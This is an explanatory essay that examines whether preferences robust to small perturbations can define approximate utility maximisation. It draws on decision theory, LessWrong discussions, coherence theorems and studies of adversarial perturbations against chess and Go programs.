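# Robustness of preferences to small perturbations as a test of approximate utility maximisation

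## Utility maximisation and why almost any behaviour fits it

A utility maximiser is an agent that always chooses the option with the highest value according to some utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes. No person, animal or computer program does this perfectly. Economists, philosophers and artificial intelligence researchers still speak of agents that come close, or that come closer as they grow more capable, so they need a standard of closeness. One candidate, from the LessWrong post *What do people mean when they say that something will become more...*, is that an agent's preferences should survive small, arbitrary-seeming changes in what it perceives or how it computes. Setting a standard is difficult because almost any behaviour exactly maximises some utility function.

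### Preferences, utilities and policies

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) introduces preference and utility with the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Utilities of 0 for Amsterdam, 1 for Bangkok and 2 for Cardiff represent this preference ordering, and so do 0, 1 and 50, because at this stage only the order of the numbers matters.

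Once chance is involved, we need to know more than the order of her preferences. Suppose someone offers her a ticket with an even chance of Amsterdam or Cardiff. Under the first set of numbers, the ticket's average utility is 1, the same as Bangkok's; under the second, it is 25, much higher than Bangkok's. To measure the distances between utilities, we vary the probability p that the ticket yields Cardiff rather than Amsterdam until she is indifferent between the ticket and Bangkok. Suppose this happens at p = 3/4. If Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff gets 1, Bangkok must get 3/4, since the ticket's expected utility (the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. Only the zero point and the unit remain arbitrary, so utilities of 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for Cardiff describe the same preferences.

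An observer who cannot ask her anything can still watch what she books. If she books Cardiff when Bangkok is also on sale, she has a revealed preference for Cardiff, which is a preference inferred from what an agent chooses when alternatives are available. Some economists hold that preference is nothing more than such choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers regard preference as a judgement that explains the choice.

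A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each possible action, in each situation. If a travel agency keeps offering our traveller a choice between Bangkok and a ticket, her best policy is to take the ticket when p is above 3/4 and Bangkok when it is below. The textbook section *Sequential Decisions* defines a policy's expected utility as the sum of the utilities of every way the world could unfold while the agent follows the policy, each multiplied by its probability. If half the agency's tickets have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.5, the best policy has an expected utility of 0.825 per offer, compared with 0.75 for always taking Bangkok and 0.7 for always taking the ticket.

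### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s which preferences permit a description of this kind. Their theorem concerns preferences over lotteries, that is, probability distributions over a fixed set of outcomes. It has four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent likes at least one as much as the other.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A.
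- Continuity: if B falls between A and C in her ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, this remains so after we mix each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery.

An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function on outcomes such that her preferences rank lotteries by their expected utility. The function is unique apart from its zero point and unit. She doesn't need to calculate expected utilities or to have heard of utility.

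The continuity axiom concerns only small changes in probability, so it does not guarantee robustness in the sense relevant here. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains it as ruling out abrupt reversals under such changes. As the chance of Cardiff rises from 0 to 1, the ticket starts out worse than Bangkok, passes through a point of indifference, and ends up better. The axiom does not cover the effects of a smudged brochure or an arithmetic error, because the formalism does not include perception or computation.

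Suppose the traveller prefers a particular ticket over Bangkok when the brochure is black and white, but prefers Bangkok over that ticket when the brochure is blue. If both brochures describe the same pair of options, she has no single ranking and the theorem does not apply to her. But if "Bangkok, from a blue brochure" counts as a separate outcome, she may satisfy all four axioms. The axioms do not specify which description to use.

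### Every agent as a perfect maximiser

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah (2018) shows that any agent can be described as a perfect utility maximiser, and notes that others had given the same construction before. Let a history h be everything that has happened up to the moment of choice. The agent's policy gives an action for each history. The utility function U(h, a) equals 1 if a is the action the policy gives after h, and 0 otherwise. An agent with this policy gets a utility of 1 at every step. No policy can do better, so the agent maximises U.

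The construction can fail when actions affect how long the process lasts, because an agent might gain by departing from the policy once to get extra steps and then collecting 1 at each of them. Making U stay at 0 forever after the first departure fixes this. The construction also works for random policies, since U can give 1 to every action that the policy might take.

Shah applies the construction to a robot that constantly twitches and to an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter "A". Both maximise expected utility perfectly, though neither seems to have preferences in the ordinary sense. An even simpler construction gives all outcomes the same utility, which makes every policy optimal.

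None of this makes the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem empty. It has real content once somebody fixes the outcomes in advance, as the Allais paradox, named after the French economist Maurice Allais, demonstrates. Offer people $2,400 for certain, or a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain money. Then offer them a 34% chance of $2,400 or a 33% chance of $2,500, and many of the same people go for the $2,500. If u is a utility function on amounts of money, the first choice implies

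0.34 u($2,400) > 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.01 u($0),

and the second implies the same inequality with the sign reversed. No u satisfies both. So here is a pattern of choice that no utility function on money can rationalise, where to rationalise choices is to find a utility function, of a stated kind, that they maximise.

The contradiction disappears if we describe the outcomes differently. Winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 may well feel worse than winning nothing after a long shot. Once we write the first as "$0 and regret", the two inequalities concern different outcomes and no longer conflict. This redescription is quite plausible, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same move is available for every violation, so no behaviour would ever fail the standard. According to the entry, some philosophers respond by constraining the descriptions, for example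 by requiring that they balance fit against simplicity or distinguish only those outcomes that an agent could reasonably care to distinguish. Others accept the conclusion and treat expected utility theory as a way of organising what we know about an agent's beliefs and desires, rather than as a standard the agent can fail.

Losing money on circular trades does not rule out utility maximisation. A traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam and Amsterdam to Cardiff will pay a little for each swap and end up where she started, with less money. The LessWrong post points out that "losing resources" can always be reframed as "spending resources" on something the agent values, in this case the swaps. We can call the money lost only if we have already decided what she may care about.

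Another objection is that this exercise confuses the agent with an observer's account of it. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* makes this point in reply to Shah: an observer's ability to rationalise some behaviour does not make the agent coherent, since coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs the agent actually has. A traveller who wants to go to Cardiff but books Amsterdam through a misclick has made a mistake, even if an onlooker can find a utility function that fits the booking. This seems right, and it helps when there is independent evidence about what the agent wants. It helps much less when behaviour is the only evidence because, as Levine notes, behaviour alone is consistent with many pairings of a goal with a model of the world. If the traveller turns down a ticket advertised at p = 0.8 and takes Bangkok, she may value Bangkok at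 0.85, or she may value it at 0.75 and doubt the advertisement.

### What "closer to a maximiser" could mean

Suppose we measure how far an agent is from maximisation by its distance from the nearest policy that maximises some utility function. If every policy maximises some utility function, the nearest one is the agent's own, so the distance is always zero and no agent is closer to maximisation than any other. The chess example in the LessWrong post illustrates this. Deep Blue, IBM's 1990s chess computer, is a much weaker player than the modern program Stockfish. But if each program's utility function can be a table of the moves it makes in each position, both programs are perfect maximisers. Requiring preferences to stay the same over time would not help, because the tables never change.

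So we need to limit which utility functions are allowed. *A simple toy coherence theorem* lets utility depend only on the state of the world at some final time. Suppose our traveller can move to any of the three cities each week, only her final location counts, and her policy is to stay put. When she starts in Amsterdam she passes up Cardiff, so her policy is optimal only if Amsterdam is worth at least as much as Cardiff. When she starts in Cardiff she passes up Amsterdam, so the reverse must hold too. The same goes for Bangkok, so all three cities must have equal value. If she has a favourite, she is not maximising utility. The general theorem is that, in worlds without chance, the policies that are optimal only when all final states have equal value are exactly those whose inconsistent choices link all the final states to one another. If utility can also include arbitrary rewards at earlier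 steps, every policy is optimal again.

This limit may be too tight, in which case it would count coherent preferences as incoherent. The traveller may hate packing, which a utility function on final states cannot represent. Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utility function would be over snapshots of the world. A commenter on the LessWrong post gives the example of choosing from a bowl of cherries, plums and oranges. He tends to pick whichever fruit he has not had lately, and he gains from every purchase. A ranking of fruits would make him look incoherent, because his preferences also depend on what he has eaten recently.

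The deviations also need a limit, because a sensible utility function fits any behaviour if the errors can be large enough, just as an odd enough one fits any behaviour with no error. If the traveller's utilities are fixed at 0, 3/4 and 1 and errors can be any size, everyone counts as an approximate maximiser, since no choice among the three cities can fall more than 1 short of the best.

Even when the utility function is fixed, "approximate maximiser" can mean at least three things. The agent may lose little on each choice, where the loss is the utility it gives up by not taking the best available option. If every choice has a loss of at most ε, the agent is an ε-maximiser. Alternatively, the agent may choose wrongly on only a small share of occasions. Or a small change to its description, such as the rule it follows, may be enough to make it an exact maximiser. An agent can be very close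 to maximising in one of these senses and very far from it in another, even when it has only two options.

Suppose the agency offers a choice between Bangkok and a ticket 100 times. In 99 of the offers, the ticket has p = 0.76, so its expected utility is 0.01 higher than Bangkok's. In the other, p = 0, so the ticket certainly leads to Amsterdam and Bangkok is better by 0.75. Three travellers share the utilities 0, 3/4 and 1 but follow different rules.

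| Rule | Wrong choices | Largest loss | Total loss | Change that makes the rule exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Bangkok | 99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | Add a test of p |
| Always the ticket | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Add a test of p |
| Ticket if p < 3/4, otherwise Bangkok | 100 | 0.75 | 1.74 | Turn "<" into ">" |

If we measure by the largest loss, the traveller who always takes Bangkok is nearest to a maximiser, although she chooses wrongly 99 times out of 100. If we measure by the share of wrong choices, the one who always takes the ticket is nearest, although this once means flying to Amsterdam for no reason. The third traveller gets every offer wrong, but changing one keystroke would make every choice right.

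Each measure also depends on something that the agent's behaviour does not determine. The size of a loss depends on the unit. On the equally valid utility scale of 1, 4 and 5, all the losses in the table are four times as large. The share of wrong choices depends on which offers come up. If every second ticket had p = 0, always taking the ticket would be wrong half the time. The size of a change depends on how we describe the agent. If we describe the travellers by their utilities instead of their rules, always taking Bangkok exactly maximises utility once Bangkok's utility rises from 0.75 to 0.76, while always taking the ticket does so only once that utility falls to 0.

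The third traveller's choices fit utilities with every sign reversed, so that Amsterdam is worth 0, Bangkok −3/4 and Cardiff −1. A ticket is then worth −p, which is more than Bangkok exactly when p is below 3/4, and this is the rule she follows. She therefore makes no mistakes in 100 choices if we allow that a person may prefer Amsterdam to Cardiff, and 100 if we don't.

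## The argument that a maximiser's preferences must survive small changes

On 21 September 2025 Nina Panickssery, an AI safety researcher, asked on the forum LessWrong what people mean when they say that something will become more like a utility maximiser. Arguments about the dangers of AI often assume that smarter systems come closer to perfect maximisation. Almost anything maximises some utility function, so she thinks this assumption holds only if the permitted utility functions are restricted so that only a very capable agent can maximise the one that fits it best. She proposes that an agent's preferences should be consistent over time and should survive small, arbitrary-seeming changes.

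We already apply a looser restriction when we judge each other. If a man says he wants to win a chess tournament and then gets drunk on the day, we think he is irrational, because we believe him about what he wants and have a rough idea of what people in his situation care about. Panickssery is looking for a formal version of this idea of a "reasonable" utility function.

### The answers Panickssery rejects

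On one common account, a better maximiser is better at making the world the way it wants. We can only apply this account if we know what the agent wants. If we infer that from its behaviour, we would have to conclude that a robot twitching on the floor wants to twitch and is fully achieving what it wants.

Simplicity doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose you want to maximise the total value of your coins and your neighbour wants to maximise the total size of his. Having the simpler goal doesn't make either of you more rational.

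An agent can satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to different degrees. It can violate independence in one choice out of a thousand or in every other choice, and over a penny or a fortune. Panickssery is therefore too quick to dismiss this measure in one line on the grounds that four axioms leave little room for differences of degree. The more serious difficulty with the measure is that nobody can identify a violation before deciding how to describe the outcomes.

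The last answer she rejects is to measure the resources an agent loses through its violations. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an entry on an explanatory website, describes theorems meant to show that an agent without a consistent ranking must be following a dominated strategy, meaning that some alternative is better in at least one respect and no worse in any other. But circular trades waste money only if the agent gets nothing it values from the swaps, so we need to know which losses count before we can call the strategy dominated.

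### Preferences that change with the clock

Consistency over time is the first half of Panickssery's own answer. Suppose a woman prefers to hold a red apple during odd hours and a green one during even hours. A trader who charges her a penny per swap makes 24 pence a day, and she ends each day with the apple she started with. Panickssery excludes such preferences because their owners lose money or energy and lose out to rivals whose preferences stay the same. Panickssery grants that the woman is truly irrational only if she cares about money and does not really want different apples at different hours.

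A commenter on the post objects that this is how sensible people live. He takes the train to work in the morning and home in the evening, and the train operator is not exploiting him. He also owns a bed for when he prefers to sleep and chairs for when he doesn't. He gains from each of these purchases and regrets none of them.

The commuter and the apple holder each pay to undo what they paid for a few hours earlier. We can tell them apart because we know why people go to work. The commuter's preference depends on whether he has a job to do, which happens to correlate with the time of day, whereas the apple holder's depends on the hour itself. An observer with only a record of their purchases could not distinguish the two.

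A preference can also depend on the date without being incoherent. AI Impacts considers a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on other days. The creature has no obvious reason of its own to change, but its owner may have a reason to want it to. If you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and your AI buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of you together could have done better. So the case for consistency over time depends partly on whom the agent trades with and works for.

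Consistency over time is also too weak a test, because it allows the lookup tables that make Deep Blue and Stockfish perfect maximisers. Deep Blue's table gives the highest rank to whatever move Deep Blue plays, even a losing one, so Stockfish's victory shows only that the two programs prefer different moves.

Robustness is supposed to close this gap, but Panickssery does not explain how. Presumably Deep Blue's table contains different preferences for positions that hardly differ. But a perfect player's table would also change abruptly between neighbouring positions, because moving one pawn by one square can turn a won position into a lost one. A program that always played the first legal move in alphabetical order would have a much smoother table, and both Deep Blue and Stockfish would easily beat it. We can use robustness to compare the programs only if we ignore the changes of move that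 help a player win. But then we have given the programs the goal of winning, and the tables are no longer their utility functions.

### The argument from noise

Panickssery's case for robustness takes two sentences. Spelled out, with a final step that she leaves unstated, it goes like this:

1. Every real agent makes errors in perception and computation.
2. If an agent's preferences turn on very subtle differences, these errors will often make it act wrongly on them.
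3. An agent that often acts wrongly on its preferences will fulfil them poorly.
4. An agent that fulfils its preferences poorly is not close to being a utility maximiser.

People and robots with cameras make errors of perception. But a chess program such as Deep Blue or Stockfish receives the exact position, so its errors must come from computation, for example when a time limit cuts a search short.

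To see how subtle preferences make errors harmful, suppose a traveller wants to go to Cardiff if the number of passengers at the gate is even and to Bangkok if it is odd. She counts them, and for each passenger there is a 1% chance that she slips and her count shifts by one. She gets the right answer only if the number of slips is even. With 200 passengers, the probability of this is

(1 + 0.98²⁰⁰)/2 ≈ 0.51,

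so she might as well toss a coin. Another traveller wants to go to Cardiff if there are more than 100 passengers. She counts just as carelessly, but with 200 people at the gate she will practically never get it wrong. The errors are the same, and only the preference for even numbers is hopeless.

How hard a difference is to detect, however, depends on the agent's tools. A stamp collector may pay a fortune for a misprint that most people would never notice, and with a magnifying glass she rarely buys the wrong stamp. A computer can distinguish two files that differ in a single character. Errors make a preference hard to act on only when it depends on differences that the agent cannot reliably detect or work out.

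This makes the argument narrower than the criterion it is meant to support. In the earlier example, a traveller's choice between Bangkok and a ticket depends on whether the brochure is blue, which is the kind of arbitrary-seeming dependence that the criterion should exclude. But she can easily see whether a brochure is blue, so perceptual noise will not stop her from getting what she wants.

An agent can also act wrongly on a preference and still fulfil it well. Some mistakes barely matter, and the agent can often guard against the serious ones. For example, the traveller who cares about even numbers can ask the airline how many passengers have checked in.

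The argument's weakest step is the one from poor fulfilment to poor maximisation. Suppose the traveller at the gate gets a utility of 1 if she flies to the city she wants and 0 otherwise, and that even and odd numbers are equally likely. If she follows her count, her expected utility is about 0.51. No policy open to her does better, since she has no other information. She therefore maximises her expected utility perfectly, even though she reaches the city she wants only about half the time. She does worse only than someone who knows the true number and gets 1 every time, and that difference is due to her ignorance. By the same standard, anyone who takes a sensible gamble and loses would be a poor maximiser.

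Panickssery also suggests a different reason for the restriction, which is that agents that violate it may be unstable or competitors may displace them. This applies to the apple holder, who loses money every hour, but not to the traveller at the gate, who pays the same fares as everyone else and is merely disappointed half the time. Competition removes agents that run out of resources, but an agent that fails to get the odd things it wants can still be rich.

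Besides competition, AI Impacts expects pressure for coherence to come from agents reforming their own preferences and from designers or training processes reforming them. The essay treats all three pressures as incentives of unknown strength. People still make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution, though well-designed computers have quickly managed other things that took humans that long. An agent may also notice an inconsistency and leave it alone because, as *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* points out, fixing it may not be worth the trouble.

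### Sensitive preferences and sensitive choices

The argument from noise assumes that an agent can act wrongly on its preferences, so its preferences must be distinct from its behaviour. But Panickssery states the criterion in terms of "implied preferences", which an observer derives from behaviour. On that reading an agent cannot act wrongly on its preferences, so if the traveller at the gate miscounts and flies to Bangkok, she prefers Bangkok.

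Preferences and choices should be distinguished because either can be sensitive to small changes without the other. Suppose a traveller values Bangkok at 3/4 on a scale from Amsterdam at 0 to Cardiff at 1. She is offered a ticket that gives her a 0.751 probability of Cardiff and otherwise takes her to Amsterdam, but she misreads the figure as 0.749 and chooses Bangkok. The small error flips her choice but leaves her ranking of the three cities unchanged. Now suppose that the traveller who cares about even numbers gets tired of counting and always books Cardiff. Her preference is as sensitive as before, but no small change in the number of passengers will flip her choice. A test of choices would therefore fail the first traveller, whose preferences are ordinary, and pass the second despite her strange ones.

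If we can look inside an agent, we may learn more than its choices show. AI Impacts compares two parked cars. The couple in one are happily spending time together. The couple in the other are stuck because one wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but the difference is real and will probably show later, when the second couple resolve their quarrel and drive off. Similarly, the mechanism behind an agent's choices may contain a stable ranking with noise added to it, or a ranking that really does depend on trivial details.

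The phrase "arbitrary-seeming" is also ambiguous. If it means a change that the agent doesn't care about, we need to know the agent's utility function before we can run the test. This is circular, and Panickssery rejected the idea of steering the world because she saw no way to define "want" without the same problem. If it means a change that seems arbitrary to us, the test measures how much the agent's concerns resemble ours, and the stamp collector fails. We could instead define small changes by the errors of the agent's own senses and calculations, without mentioning what it wants. That definition isn't circular, but the preference for blue brochures would pass the test.

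### Misread preferences and models with exceptions

The commenter who gave the train example also gave the fruit bowl example. He thinks apparent inconsistency may only mean that the observer has misidentified what the preferences are about. Philosophers and economists have discussed similar cases for decades. The philosopher Schwarz lists several in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, including the economist Amartya Sen's example of a polite guest who prefers the second-largest slice of cake.

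A guest who never takes the largest slice will choose a small slice over a medium one. If a large slice is added to the plate, she will take the medium one instead. She does very badly on a test of robustness, because adding a slice she doesn't take reverses her choice between the other two, even though her rule hasn't changed. Schwarz notes that alleged counterexamples to expected utility theory generally assume that utility is a function of material goods. The inconsistency disappears if we count whether she takes the largest slice on the plate as part of the outcome.

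The guest's case shows that a preference can seem to flip because we have misdescribed it, so we should look for a better description before we call an agent incoherent. But the same defence would cover someone who took the medium slice only when the plate was blue, and Sen's example persuades us only because we already know about politeness.

Another commenter suggests that we call something irrational to the extent that our model of it needs exceptions. "Achieve wins in chess" is a good model of Stockfish. A model of a weaker player also needs a number for strength, such as a rating of 1950, but people don't usually call limited ability irrational. Some Go programs play at a superhuman level except that they treat certain cyclic patterns of stones as unbeatable, and this exception makes them irrational by the commenter's definition. The same goes for a person whose preferences are sensible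 except that they will swap apples, bananas and oranges in a circle.

Panickssery's objection about coins doesn't apply to this suggestion, which compares how many exceptions two agents need rather than how simple their goals are. The suggestion also allows for degrees of utility maximisation, which the triviality problem had ruled out. Its drawback, which the commenter accepts, is that the answer depends on the observer. A person might look like a utility maximiser to a much less intelligent observer and nothing like one to a superintelligent AI. To call an agent rational in general, he would ask how it fares under a wide range of accurate and simple models.

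The number of exceptions also depends on the model's vocabulary, so counting them helps only if we first agree on one. If we had a word for "an apple that is red in odd hours or green in even ones", the apple holder would count as always wanting the same thing. A commenter on *A simple toy coherence theorem* makes the general point that everything is an optimiser relative to some way of encoding the world.

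### Utility that depends only on the end

A commenter on Panickssery's post gives a standard answer to questions like hers, which is to assign value only to final states, as *A simple toy coherence theorem* (August 2024) by the AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell does. This restriction does not require preferences to be stable under small changes. The theorem is set in a deterministic Markov decision process, where the agent sees the state of the world at each time step and acts, and the state and action together determine the next state. Only the state at the final time T has value.

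Given the values of the final states, we can work backwards to find what each earlier state is worth:

V[S, t] = max V[S′, t+1], over all states S′ that the agent can reach from S in one step.

A policy is optimal exactly when it always moves to a reachable state with the highest value. The proof involves looking for inconsistencies in a policy. In an example from a reader's comment, a building has a front door, a side door and two prize rooms, A and B. Both doors lead to both rooms, and a visitor who enters a room later leaves with one of its prizes. The visitor goes to room A and takes a car if he starts at the front door, but goes to room B and takes a boat if he starts at the side door.

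If this policy is optimal, rooms A and B must be worth the same to the visitor, because he chose each when he could have had the other. Since an optimal visitor takes the best prize in whichever room he enters, the car and the boat must also be worth the same. If a similar pair of choices links the boat to a bicycle, all three prizes have equal value. When such links connect every final state, the policy is optimal only for someone who values all final states equally.

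The converse also holds. If the links leave some prizes unconnected, we can put linked prizes into groups, rank the groups by the visitor's choices between them and number them in order. The ranking has no cycles, because a cycle would have linked its groups together. The numbers form a utility function that the policy maximises and that doesn't give every prize the same value.

Real agents make small mistakes, and Wentworth and Lorell say the theorem extends easily to them. Suppose the visitor loses at most ε on each choice. If he chooses inconsistently between the two rooms, their values differ by at most ε. He may lose another ε when he picks a prize, so the car and the boat may differ by as much as 2ε. These differences add up along a chain. If ten links separate the best prize, worth 1, from the worst, worth 0, then 20ε must be at least 1, and we can conclude only that he may lose 0.05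 or more on some choice. Long chains of inconsistent choices are therefore weak evidence against approximate maximisation.

The theorem succeeds with the chess programs where robustness failed, at least against an opponent who always replies to a position in the same way. A rook on d1 and a rook on d2 can both move to d3 or d4. Suppose that, with everything else on the board the same, a program wins after moving the rook from d1 to d3 but loses after moving it from d2 to d4. If only the result counts, this policy is optimal only if winning and losing are equally good. The lookup table can't make the policy optimal, because it rewards individual moves and this setting allows rewards only at the end of the game.

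*Coherence of Caches and Agents* relies on the same restriction to long-term utility. The commenter who recommends the theorem under Panickssery's post agrees that "reasonable" means non-myopic, or concerned with some future state of the world. An agent that fails the test may still maximise something, but mostly in the near term. The commenter would like to extend this to distance in space, which the theorem doesn't cover.

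The restriction has a loophole, however. The visitor's choices conflict only because different routes lead to the same room. If the state of the world includes a record of how he got there, "room A by the front door" and "room A by the side door" are separate states, and he can prefer one without preferring the other. Steve Byrnes, another commenter, points out that any path is the best way to reach the state it ends in if all paths start from one place and never merge, and he gets the reply "Technically correct."

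Byrnes points out that because the laws of physics preserve information, a preference never to use one's little finger is equivalent to some extremely complicated preference about the speeds of air molecules on 1 January 2050. He thinks this is an irrelevant technicality because, as far as anyone can measure, many different histories in the real world lead to the same final state. He is probably right about any agent we could build, but his reason depends on limits to what agents can measure, and the theorem assumes that they can see everything.

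Wentworth and Lorell admit that uncertainty about the current state "completely destroys the proof". An agent that doesn't know which state it is in cannot choose by the value of that state, and it may also want to use its surroundings to store information for later. Suppose the visitor arrives in the dark and can't tell the rooms apart. He may walk into room A from one door and room B from the other even though he badly wants the car. So the theorem does not apply to agents with noisy perception, which are the agents Panickssery's argument is about.

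### Which utility functions each restriction excludes

The two halves of Panickssery's criterion and the restriction to final states exclude different utility functions. In this table, a small change is one too small for the agent to detect.

| Utility function | Consistency over time | Robustness to small changes | Only the final state counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every outcome has the same utility | Allowed | Allowed | Set aside as trivial |
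| A fixed table of preferred chess moves | Allowed | Allowed if the program reads the board exactly | Excluded |
| Red apples in odd hours, green in even hours | Excluded | Allowed, except on the stroke of the hour | Excluded |
| The little-finger rule, restated as speeds of air molecules in 2050 | Allowed | Excluded | Allowed |
| Amsterdam above Bangkok, Bangkok above Cardiff | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

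Robustness is most useful for ruling out the restated little-finger rule. Wentworth and Lorell's restriction to utility functions over final states allows this rule, but no agent could measure the molecules well enough to act on it, so it fails the robustness test. The restriction rules out total indifference, which survives any amount of noise, and the chess table, which passes the robustness test as long as the program reads the board exactly.

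None of the restrictions rules out a traveller's preference for Amsterdam over Cardiff, even if it seems strange to everyone who knows her. The preference is stable, easy to act on and entirely about where she ends up. If she books Cardiff by mistake every time, we will need evidence other than her bookings to discover the mistake.

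## Which changes count as small and irrelevant

Panickssery wants an agent's preferences to stay the same under small, arbitrary-seeming changes. Measuring how much the agent's input changes isn't a suitable way to define "small" precisely, because some tiny changes in the input ought to change the choice.

Suppose a chess player can sacrifice her queen to force checkmate with a rook on Black's back row, where the king is trapped behind three unmoved pawns. If the outermost of those pawns were one square further forward, the king could escape to the square it left, and she would be giving up her queen for a rook. The two positions differ by the placement of one pawn, but she should sacrifice her queen only in the first.

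Such cases are easy to find in bulk. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 500 pairs of chess positions that are one move apart. The standard text notations for the two boards had to be at least 90% similar, but their Stockfish evaluations had to differ by at least 0.8 of a pawn.

Hu and colleagues also tested a large change that should not matter. Rotating a chess board by 180° moves every piece to a different square, but if there are no pawns and castling is impossible, the game is the same. They had six language models rate 500 positions before and after rotation. Even the most consistent model's two ratings were within three pawns for only 10.6% of the pairs, and the models often classified the rotated positions as illegal. A test limited to similar inputs would have missed these failures.

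### A definition based on value

A perturbation is a change in an agent's input, internal computation or action, or in the description of its options. If a perturbation changes which option the agent chooses, we can call that a flip. A perturbation is irrelevant if it leaves the values of the available options unchanged or nearly unchanged.

To write this down, let Q(x, a) be the value of option a in situation x. A perturbation turns x into x′ and each option a into a corresponding option a′. It is irrelevant within a tolerance η if

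|Q(x, a) − Q(x′, a′)| ≤ η for every option a.

We need to match each option before the change with its counterpart after it, because the same option can look different. When the chessboard turns by 180°, moving a rook from e1 to e8 becomes moving it from d8 to d1. A program that chooses the first move before the turn and the second after it has not flipped its preference.

The values we use to judge whether a change is relevant cannot come from the choices we are testing. Otherwise any change that made an agent choose differently, such as printing a brochure in blue, would count as relevant, and no agent could fail the test.

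The rules of a game define winning, but someone still has to work out who is winning in a given position. For small problems, a program can do this exactly. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes programs that prove whether a group of stones can survive in the board game Go. In one problem where Black can save his stones, a neural network scored the position 0.99 for White on a scale from −1 to 1. The study suggests that the network misjudged it because the pattern is rare in training games.

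The rules of chess sometimes guarantee that two positions have equal value even though nobody knows that value. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used this to test Leela Chess Zero, a program far stronger than any human. They rotated and reflected boards without pawns, swapped the two players' positions, and compared the program's ratings before and after a forced move. If the ratings differ a lot, at least one must be wrong, and even a beginner can see that without knowing which one it is. In some cases, rotating or mirroring the board changed the estimated chance of winning by as much as 69%.

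Even a left–right reflection of a chess position may be only nearly irrelevant, because it puts the king on a square from which it may not castle. Castling was still possible in the original position in 349 of the 500 mirrored pairs that Hu and colleagues used, so the two positions in those pairs did not allow quite the same moves. The researchers kept a pair only if Stockfish rated the two positions within 0.8 of a pawn of each other.

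The third option is to ask a stronger player, which is how researchers have judged altered positions in Go.

### Adding meaningless stones in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. The strongest programs follow the design of AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained by having it play against itself. A neural network estimates the chance of winning and suggests moves, and a search then looks ahead from those moves. The number of simulations measures how far the search goes.

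Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, looked for Go positions in which adding one or two meaningless stones makes such a program blunder. They took positions from recorded games and added either one stone or one of each colour, without changing whose turn it was. The added stones had to be inside territory that already clearly belonged to one player, where playing usually wastes a turn.

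Lan and colleagues checked that the stones were meaningless by using KataGo, the strongest program they tested, as an "examiner" running 800 simulations. Each stone had to change the examiner's estimated chance of winning about as little as passing would, with a tolerance of 0.1. The estimates for the original and altered positions also had to be within 0.1 of each other. Because the new stones might also make the examiner misjudge the position, Lan and colleagues made it consider its best move from the original position when it evaluated the altered one.

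A program can be right to change its move even when a new stone leaves its chance of winning the same, because the stone might spoil one winning move and create another. Lan and colleagues therefore also required that the original move be good in both positions, and that the new move lower the chance of winning by at least 0.5 in both.

In one example, KataGo, playing Black with 50 simulations, chose to capture a group of white stones. After Lan and colleagues added two stones in places that made no difference, KataGo saved four of its own stones instead and gave up much more territory.

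They tested this version of KataGo on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, had played against itself. They found a losing move in 13 of the games (68%) when they added two stones, but in only 4 when they added one. The paper's abstract gives 58% for losing moves, but in the detailed results 58% is the share of games in which the added stones made KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning inaccurate. At 25 simulations or fewer, two added stones produced a losing move in every game.

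Three amateur players then looked at 100 examples from all the experiments. They quickly recognised the added stones as meaningless in 90% of cases, and agreed about the rest after discussing them. They could also see that the new move was wrong in every case where the network played without search, but in only 70% of cases where it searched. The abstract instead uses the 90% figure for how often they recognised the bad moves.

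A game counted towards these percentages if KataGo made a bad move in any one of its altered positions, and there were about 600,000 of these per game on average. With 50 simulations, the attack on KataGo's moves queried the program about 90,000 times per game. KataGo could therefore choose well in nearly all of the altered positions and still fail in 68% of the games, so the percentages don't show that it usually blunders when someone adds a stone.

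The examiner may also be unreliable, because it used the same neural network as the KataGo it was judging and differed only in how far it searched. If both misjudged a position in the same way, the test would miss the mistake. The amateurs' verdicts help because amateurs don't share the network's blind spots, but they could not judge 30% of the moves, and for those the examiner's verdict is the only evidence.

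Adding stones also changed the list of recent moves, which the networks receive as input along with the board. Lan and colleagues found that many attacks worked because the networks relied too heavily on the last move. When they averaged the suggestions of KataGo's network over two orderings of the moves, the success rate of the attack without search fell from 84% to 58% for one stone and from 100% to 89% for two. The order in which stones were played rarely matters in Go, so the change to the move history was as irrelevant as the added stones.

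A stronger program was not always more robust. KataGo beats Leela Zero, another of the four programs in the study, in more than 99% of games when both use 800 simulations. Lan and colleagues compared their networks without search, counting a move or estimate as bad if it involved an error of at least 0.7 in the chance of winning. Adding two stones produced a bad move less often for KataGo than for Leela Zero (82% of games versus 93%), but a bad estimate more often (94% versus 84%).

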